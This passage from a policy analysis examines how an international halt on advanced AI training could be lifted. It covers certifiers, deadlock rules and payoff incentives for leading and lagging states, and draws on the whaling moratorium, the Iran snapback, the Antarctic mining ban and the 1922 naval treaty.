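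A requirement to submit plans could give governments a less obvious veto. Finke suggests that each signatory might have to submit a plan for handling the effects of advanced AI before the cap could rise. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments had to submit new plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. If the cap could rise only after every plan had arrived, any government could block the increase by not submitting its own. To prevent this, the agreement would have to let the cap rise even if some plans were missing.

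Tests with fixed procedures and proofs that a computer can check would give a state that wants to delay the least room to object. However, they cover only part of the danger. Relying on them alone would make resumption harder to delay but might let training resume too soon.

### Who certifies the result

Even precise criteria need somebody to apply them. The main candidates differ in who appoints them and how easily one government could stall their work:

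| Certifier | Who appoints it | How a delaying state could stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Panel named by governments | Each government names its own experts | Name them late, or have them withhold their signatures |
| Independent agency | The parties jointly choose its head | Block the appointment or the budget, or veto its findings |
| National AI safety institutes | Each government runs its own | Keep its own institute from reporting, or reject the others' results |

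A panel named by governments is the easiest to set up, but some of its members may vote as their governments wish. Suppose a panel has nine members, three of whom always vote for delay, and each of the other six independently votes to clear a safe system 90 per cent of the time. If five votes are enough, the panel will clear a safe system 89 per cent of the time. If six are needed, it will do so only 53 per cent of the time, and if the vote must be unanimous, it never will.

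A lower voting threshold makes it easier for a leader to win an early restart. If the three biased members always voted to resume, and each of the other members wrongly cleared an unsafe system 10 per cent of the time, the panel would clear it 11 per cent of the time with a five-vote rule and 1.6 per cent with a six-vote rule. This assumes that the other members make their mistakes independently. Experts with the same training and data would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real error rates could be higher.

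**An independent agency** would have its own staff and could build expertise over years. The Coalition Technical Body in the draft by Scher and colleagues could serve as one, since it may test models and use the results to propose new training limits. But the Executive Council has to agree on the appointment of its Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. The Council also adopts the budget by consensus, and its members pay for it. Either the United States or China could therefore leave the agency without a head or money, and either could also veto its decisions.

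A government could prevent a certifier from working instead of disputing its findings. The United States did something similar to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, whose judges are appointed by consensus among the members. It blocked new appointments from 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear any new appeal.

Under widely used United Nations rules for commercial arbitration, an outside authority chooses an arbitrator if the two sides cannot agree on one. A halt agreement could similarly name an official to fill vacant seats when members cannot agree. It could also let a Director-General stay in office until a successor arrived, and carry over the previous year's budget if members failed to adopt a new one. It could set a deadline for each report, although the certifier would then need permission to report that it did not know.

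Several countries already have AI safety institutes, and the British and American ones have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty built on a network of these institutes. They would set the computing threshold above which the treaty's rules applied, examine models during training and decide whether a model's risks were acceptable. If they judged the risks unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development paused.

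The same paper reports that an institute may be able to run the most thorough tests only on models from its own country, because those tests require a security clearance and access to a model's inner workings. China would then have to accept an American institute's certification of American models. The institutes could agree to recognise one another's results, but a government that wanted delay could refuse and plausibly cite secrecy as the reason.

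None of these bodies can certify more than the science allows. According to the paper, small changes in the wording of test questions can alter a model's results considerably, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot yet serve as certificates of safety. If the treaty required proof of safety today, an honest certifier would have to refuse to certify, and a state behind in AI would get the delay it wanted without having to object.

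### How the whaling ban outlasted its scientific test

The International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling is the fullest example of a temporary ban that could be lifted on scientific grounds. Governments set up the commission under a 1946 convention to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. In 1982, after decades of excessive hunting, its members voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling. The commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season and committed the commission to keeping the ban under review on "the best scientific advice" and assessing its effects by 1990.

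The whaling ban had no end date. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018), any change to catch limits needs a three-quarters majority, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes could keep the limits at zero. Norway and a few other members formally objected, which exempted them from the ban. Japan also objected but later withdrew its objection, and kept catching whales under an exception for scientific research.

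The International Whaling Commission's scientists spent over eight years developing a procedure for calculating safe catches. Members accepted a draft in 1992 and the finished version two years later. But the Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) barred its use until members had also agreed on a complete set of rules, including inspection. Even then, the Commission would have to approve each catch limit the scientists calculated, so the whaling states still needed to win two political decisions after passing the scientific test.

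The demand for inspection also had a legitimate basis, since the same resolution recorded that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. A state might likewise have good reason to add conditions to an AI halt after discovering that another party had cheated.

Eleven years later, the members still had no inspection scheme. The International Whaling Commission's *Report of the Revised Management Scheme Working Group* (2005) describes talks on a package that included observers on ships, DNA records of whale meat, animal welfare and the division of costs. At least some countries opposed each element of the chair's proposal. Months of further work produced no consensus on a single option and left most elements with more options than before.

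Norway offered an electronic box, costing less than £8,500, that recorded a ship's position, each harpoon shot and each whale hauled in. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Germany and Spain objected that it could not record everything they wanted to know, such as how long each whale took to die. Whaling states also resisted some demands. Japan, for instance, held that the Commission had no authority over trade. Members disagreed, too, about whether adopting the scheme should lift the ban.

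In 2007 the Commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse. The science was no longer the main obstacle. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2007) reported that, according to an analysis at a meeting that year, the procedure's developers had sufficiently addressed the scientific concerns behind the ban, and the procedure would be a reasonable way to manage commercial whaling, "should it ever resume".

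Japan last tried to lift the ban on commercial whaling in September 2018. It proposed catch limits only for whale populations that the Commission's scientists had found healthy, a new committee to recommend those limits, and a simple majority for future changes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that 27 members voted for the package, 41 voted against and two abstained. Japan needed 51 of the 68 votes cast. It would have lost under a simple majority too, so by then the voting rule alone did not explain why the ban survived.

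Some opponents raised scientific points, such as unresolved differences in the counts of Antarctic minke whales. Others objected to commercial whaling as such, and a better count would not have changed their votes. Australia cited its national policy against commercial whaling. In response to the complaint that the Commission had set no commercial catch limits, New Zealand said that it had set them at zero. In *The International Whaling Commission*, the UK Government opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities.

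The whaling case is good evidence that passing a technical test changes little if a political vote must follow, because members can vote on grounds that the test does not cover. It is not evidence that states use bans to gain on a rival, since these states did not want whaling fleets of their own. A state behind in AI could also vote on grounds outside the test, and would have more to gain by doing so.

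At the same 2018 meeting, the Commission gave scientific advice more weight in renewing the separate limits for aboriginal whaling in Alaska, Greenland, Russia and the Caribbean. These renewals had been a recurring political fight. Members voted 58 to seven, with five abstentions, to renew the limits automatically every six years if the scientists advised that the hunts would not harm the whales and certain other safeguards were met. An AI agreement could similarly raise its cap when the certifier reported a pass, without another vote. But most opponents of commercial whaling already accepted the aboriginal hunts, and several countries still objected to automatic renewal. Governments would find it much harder to give up their final say over more powerful AI.

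Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the International Whaling Commission (IWC). The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) says that the withdrawal would take effect on 30 June 2019 and that commercial whaling would resume in Japan's own waters the next day. Japan would hunt only species the Commission's scientists had assessed as abundant, and it would calculate its catch limits with the procedure the Commission had accepted 25 years earlier but never used.

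An AI leader could leave a blocked halt in the same way, by announcing that its systems had passed the agreed test and that it would keep following the agreed safety rules. Other governments would find it harder to justify sanctions against a state that had met their own criteria, so published criteria could weaken a laggard's veto without formally overriding it. But the leader would be judging its own systems, and a mistake about AI could do far more damage than a mistake about the number of minke whales.

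## What happens when the parties cannot agree

Even with good resumption criteria, the leader and the laggard may disagree about whether to restart training, so the agreement needs a rule for deadlock. In the worked example, another year of halt gives the laggard 8 points and takes 20 from the leader. A deadlock rule decides only whose interest prevails and doesn't change either number. Other terms can change the numbers, by slowing the laggard's catching up (m) or by making it forgo more while it waits (c).

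### Four rules for a deadlock

The two states' combined outcome is best if the halt ends once another year would add less than 8 points of safety for each. The leader would end it as soon as that gain fell below 22 points, and the laggard would never end it. The table shows the outcome under each of four rules if neither state paid the other.

| Rule | When the halt ends | Who can charge for consent | Likely error |
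|---|---|---|---|
| It continues until all agree to end it | Never, in this example | The laggard | Too long |
| It lapses unless all agree to renew it | Once s falls below 22 | The leader | Too short |
| It ends on certification unless all object | When the certifier reports a pass | Neither state directly | Whichever error the certifier makes |
| A small group decides by majority | When the group's middle member wants to resume | The middle member | Depends on that member's interests |

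Making the halt lapse by default shifts hold-up power from the laggard to the leader. Suppose s is 20. Another year of halt is then worth 26 points to the laggard and −2 to the leader, a joint gain of 24. The leader can let the halt lapse to avoid losing its 2 points, or demand compensation for renewing it. The laggard would give up to 26 points, and would give 14 if the two split the joint gain equally.

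The laggard could also persuade the leader to renew the halt by slowing its own build-up of chips. If the leader lost 3.3 months of its lead over the year instead of 4, it would be no worse off renewing the halt than letting it lapse. A halt that lapses by default therefore gives the laggard a reason to offer limits on chips that it would otherwise resist.

If the two states cannot strike such a deal, a halt that continues by default can last too long, and one that lapses by default can end too early. Continuing it too long can make them jointly worse off by up to 16 points a year, when waiting no longer adds any safety. Ending it too early can deprive them of up to 28 points a year, when s is just under 22. Suppose that s starts at 40 and halves every two years as safety research advances. It would be best to end the halt after about four years and eight months, but it would end after about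 21 months if it lapsed by default and would never end if it continued by default.

Governments can still end a halt that has run too long, but they may be unable to undo a premature restart. Anyone who greatly fears a premature restart should therefore prefer a halt that continues by default. Negotiators could also have the halt continue by default for some years and then lapse unless the parties renew it. Finke proposes something similar, with a five-year limit. In the example, switching the default after four or five years would work well, but negotiators would have to choose the date without knowing how fast s would fall.

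Under the certification rule, training resumes when the certifier reports a pass, unless every state objects. The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995. A panel's ruling in a trade dispute takes effect unless all members, including the country that won, vote against it. Before then, the losing country could block it.

Suppose the certifier reports a pass in 90 per cent of years when s is 2, and mistakenly does so in 10 per cent of years when s is 20. When s is 2, the laggard gains an average of only 0.8 points from the certifier's mistakes, compared with the 8 it could gain with a veto. When s is 20, the mistakes cause an average joint loss of 2.4 points, compared with 24 if the halt lapsed.

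Under this rule, the objection is nearly useless as a safeguard, because the leader would have to object to its own restart to overturn a mistaken pass, and it would do that only if s were above 22. Letting two-thirds of the members overturn a pass would be safer and would still prevent a single laggard from overturning one.

Letting a small group control changes to the agreement is the solution closest to existing proposals. Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have this control, so that their agreement can adapt quickly. But a small group would not resolve a deadlock between the United States and China if both keep a veto.

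Majority voting could break that deadlock if the group included a country with no lead to win or lose. On a council of three, that country's vote would decide the outcome. If it gave up benefits worth 7 points a year during the halt, it would vote to resume training once s fell below 7, close to the joint threshold of 8.

But both powers would try to buy the deciding vote, and each would have to accept being outvoted. When s is 2, the laggard would lose the 8 points it could have gained by blocking. When s is 15, another year of halt would leave the leader 7 points worse off. The LessWrong critique of Plan A doubted that either government would let third countries hold the deciding vote, and these losses give both a reason to refuse.

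### Restoring a halt after training resumes

A state behind in AI normally gives up its veto permanently when it agrees to lift a halt, which is one reason to demand large concessions. It might demand less if the agreement let a single state bring the halt back. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had such a rule for sanctions, known as the snapback. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in exchange. Any state in the deal could then start a 30-day countdown to the sanctions' return by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments.

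To stop the countdown, the Council had to pass a resolution continuing the relief, which required at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to keep the sanctions off, while the United States, Britain or France could each have vetoed further relief. In the 1990s a veto could keep the sanctions on Iraq in place, but under this rule a veto could bring back sanctions that the Council had already lifted.

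France, Germany and Britain started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. Their power to restore the sanctions this way would end on 18 October, when the resolution that granted it expired. They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. By their account, Iran did not take up the offer. A state ahead in AI could bargain in the same way over a halt that was about to lapse.

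On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the sanctions relief by nine votes to four, with two abstentions. A week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia, China and Iran called the three European countries' action "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the rule by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, by keeping some national sanctions and by skipping earlier steps for settling disputes. Security Council Report noted that some analysts expected Russia and China to obstruct the committee and expert panel that would oversee the sanctions.

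The United States tried to trigger the rule in 2020, after leaving the deal, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt. Even an automatic rule therefore depends on enough states accepting that the trigger was valid. The 2025 votes are also a weak test of the rule's power, because the extra relief would have failed under simple majority voting too.

An AI agreement would need a stricter trigger. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, the British representative maintained that the rule required only a notification from one participant. A state behind in AI with that power could restart the halt whenever it wanted another 8 points. Requiring an independent certifier to confirm the violation within the 30 days would limit this. But the halt could not undo training that had already taken place, and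 a leading state that disputed the trigger would have its chips running at home.

### The way round a veto in Antarctica

The ban on mining in Antarctica continues by default, but it includes a way around a party that keeps objecting. Governments adopted it in Madrid in October 1991 as part of a protocol on protecting the Antarctic environment, and it took effect in January 1998. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, the ban has no end date and only the procedure for changing it becomes easier in 2048, though people often mistakenly call it a 50-year ban.

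Until then, removing the ban requires unanimity among the Consultative Parties, the countries that take part in governing Antarctica. From 2048 any one of them may call a review conference. Article 25 of the protocol, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), sets the terms for lifting the ban after such a conference:

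- A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
- Three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties must ratify it, including every one of the 1991 group.
- The change must include binding rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable and under what conditions.

Each state in the 1991 group can therefore still block the change by refusing to ratify it. But if a change the conference adopted is not in force after three years, any party may announce its withdrawal from the protocol and leave two years later.

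The United States made this withdrawal clause a condition of signing, according to a congressional committee text quoted in Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024). In June 1991 the talks in Madrid failed to reach consensus on the review article, and a British minister told Parliament that the Americans wanted more time to consider how the ban could be amended (Hansard, 1991). On 3 July President Bush announced that the United States would sign. He said in a statement that the new terms protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

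A similar clause in an AI agreement would suit the hold-up problem well, because the leader could leave only after most members had voted to resume and a few had blocked the result, not just because it wanted to train. The Antarctic waiting periods would be far too long, since a laggard could gain 40 points by blocking for five years. If the agreement allowed three months for ratification and two months' notice, the laggard would gain about 3 points and the leader would lose about 8.

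The clause would also need enough voters besides the leader and the laggard. If only the United States and China voted, they would tie whenever they disagreed, and the leader would have no majority to cite.

Nobody has used the Antarctic clause, and nobody can before 2048. The ban has held partly because mining there would be extremely difficult, and all the Consultative Parties reaffirmed it in 2023. Still, some preparation may be under way. The operators of a Russian survey ship say it has mapped billions of tons of Antarctic oil and gas. Russia says the surveys are scientific research, which the protocol permits, but a large South African political party calls them exploration for later extraction. States in an AI halt could similarly prepare by adding chips they were not yet allowed to train on.

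### Limiting build-up during the halt

If the laggard did not catch up during a halt, it would have much less reason to prolong it. If the leader lost none of its lead (m = 0), the laggard's payoff to delay would fall from 8 points to −4 (0 + 2 − 6). The payoff is negative whenever the leader loses less than 4/3 of a month of its lead each year.

| Months of lead lost per year (m) | Laggard's payoff | Leader's payoff | Laggard wants the halt if s exceeds | Leader wants the halt if s exceeds |
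|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | −20 | −6 | 22 |
| 4/3 | 0 | −12 | 2 | 14 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 | 6 | 10 |

A limit on new chips is the most obvious way to reduce m, and it could still allow some growth. In the simple version of Gan's model, a laggard's computing capacity could grow by nearly 60 per cent a year before its catch-up time fell by more than 4/3 of a month. This is true whether the laggard mostly copies the leader or does half the work itself. Without a limit, capacity would probably grow much faster.

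But better software could use up that allowance. Epoch AI's figures imply that each unit of computation now supports about 1.8 times as much work by AI agents as it did a year earlier. If agents did most of the research and this improvement continued during a halt, the laggard's catch-up time would fall by about 1.7 months a year, even with no new chips. The laggard would still gain about 1 point by waiting. Part of the improvement probably came from new models, which a halt would prevent. The rest is a reason to combine a limit on chips with restrictions on research, as Scher and colleagues do.

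The agreement would have to limit the world's total number of chips. Fixing each country's share would not be enough, because in Gan's model catch-up time falls even though the shares never change.

Such a limit would also make each side forgo more benefits during the halt, because hospitals and companies need chips to run existing models. If this added 2 points a year to what each side forgoes, the joint threshold for ending the halt would rise from 8 to 10.

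Getting the laggard to sign is harder. If m is 4, the laggard gains from a halt whatever it thinks about safety, but if m is zero, it gains only if it believes that a year of halt adds more than 6 points of safety. Some influential people in China doubt that the dangers are so great. The same limits would make the leader more willing to join.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, so they do not expect a halt to preserve countries' current positions. Negotiators could compromise by letting the country that is behind catch up somewhat before the limits take effect, or by restricting something the leader has that the other country fears.

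### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined a limit on build-up with a compromise of this kind. Article IV (printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest warships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The ratio between the three largest navies was 5:5:3. Under Article XIX, the same three powers agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This made it harder for the American and British fleets to operate near Japan, and historians usually see it as part of what Japan received for accepting the lower figure.

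The treaty's members could change the ratio only by mutual agreement, but any one of them could end the whole treaty on two years' notice, at the earliest on 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it on that date. Saito, its ambassador in Washington, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and considered it "inadmissible" to let the treaty continue. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

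In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied that countries were entitled to equal security but not equal armaments, since their defensive needs differed. He hoped the powers would use the two years to negotiate. They met in London, but Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were not alarmed, because they were convinced they could win an arms race.

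Japan's decision is some of the best historical evidence of how a laggard treats an agreement that locks in its inferior position. Japan accepted that position for more than a decade but left on the first date the treaty allowed. The ratio was not the only reason, because the Japanese military had by then gained power and seized Manchuria. The case suggests that the danger in a halt that prevents catching up is that a laggard will want to leave early, especially if one state can end the agreement for everyone.

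### Raising the ceiling in equal steps

At the London talks, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" for all three navies. An American account hosted by the online library ibiblio describes this as changing the ratio from 5-5-3 to 3-3-3 or 5-5-5. The Americans refused, arguing that equal navies would give Japan superiority because it had less to defend. Governments could have the same argument about AI if they agreed to resume training in equal steps, because "equal" can mean several things.

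Suppose the largest training run allowed is 100 units of computation for the leader and 40 for the laggard, so the leader's limit is 2.5 times the laggard's. Raising both limits by 20 units reduces that ratio to 2, while raising both by half, to 150 and 60, leaves it at 2.5. A single limit for both, as in Plan A, removes the leader's advantage in the permitted size of training runs. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects China to agree partly because an "enforced tie" suits the country that is losing.

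A common ceiling gives the laggard a strong reason to wait until it catches up, but none after that. Suppose it starts seven months behind and catches up within a year while the leader stands still. During that year, the laggard gains 17 points (21 + 2 − 6) and the leader loses 29. Once they are level, another year of waiting doesn't change the lead, so the laggard loses 4 points and the leader loses 8. Both would then want to raise the ceiling if s stayed at 2.

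The agreement could therefore schedule the first increase for about a year after the ceiling took effect, when the laggard would no longer gain from blocking it. By then, the leader would have given up a lead worth 21 points. It would sign only if it expected the first year to add a great deal of safety (more than 31 points on these numbers) or the agreement to bring large gains later.

Each later increase in the ceiling could take effect on schedule unless the certifier reported a failed test. This would avoid a separate vote, and a new chance for hold-up, at every step. After a failure, the ceiling would stay where it was until the problem had been fixed. To stop an increase, the laggard would have to persuade the certifier that something was wrong.

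### Benefits that begin when training resumes

Negotiators could also make the laggard lose more by waiting, without limiting how much it catches up. The agreement could promise it a share of the gains from more advanced AI, fixed before the halt begins and payable only once training resumes. This share would add to c, the benefits the laggard forgoes during the halt. If each year of delay deprived it of a share worth 9 points, its payoff to delay would fall from 8 to −1. The leader would still want to resume, although it would lose 11 points from another year of delay instead of 20 because it would avoid paying the share for that year.

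The laggard must lose the share for each year of delay, rather than receive it later. Suppose the leader owed a single payment whenever training restarted, and the laggard valued money 5 per cent less for each year of waiting. A year's delay would then cost the laggard 8 points only if the payment were worth 160. It would be better to make annual payments between fixed dates, say from 2032 to 2042, so that each year of halt after 2032 permanently removed one payment. A bonus that shrank by 9 points each year would also work and would be cheaper, since 27 points would be enough to deter three years of blocking.

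A share worth 14 points a year has a special property in the worked example. It makes each side's payoff to another year of halt equal to s − 8:

Laggard: 12 + s − 6 − 14 = s − 8

Leader: −12 + s − 10 + 14 = s − 8

Both states would then want to end the halt when s fell below 8, which is also the best time for them jointly. Because they would agree on when to end it, it would hardly matter whether the halt continued or lapsed by default. A share above 20 points would be too large, because the leader would rather prolong the halt than hand over that much, even with s at 2.

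The laggard would need a way to enforce any payment due after the vote, such as a right to restore the halt if a certifier confirmed that payments had stopped. These figures also assume payment in money or medicines, not in technology that would narrow the lead.

A promised share would also do little to persuade a laggard to join a very long halt. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might last decades, and few governments would accept slower development now for payments that might go to a distant successor. For a halt of a few years, the main problem would be choosing the amount, since nobody can measure k, c or C in advance. A percentage of the leader's AI revenue would at least rise with what the leader gained by resuming, while a fixed sum could turn out to be far too small.
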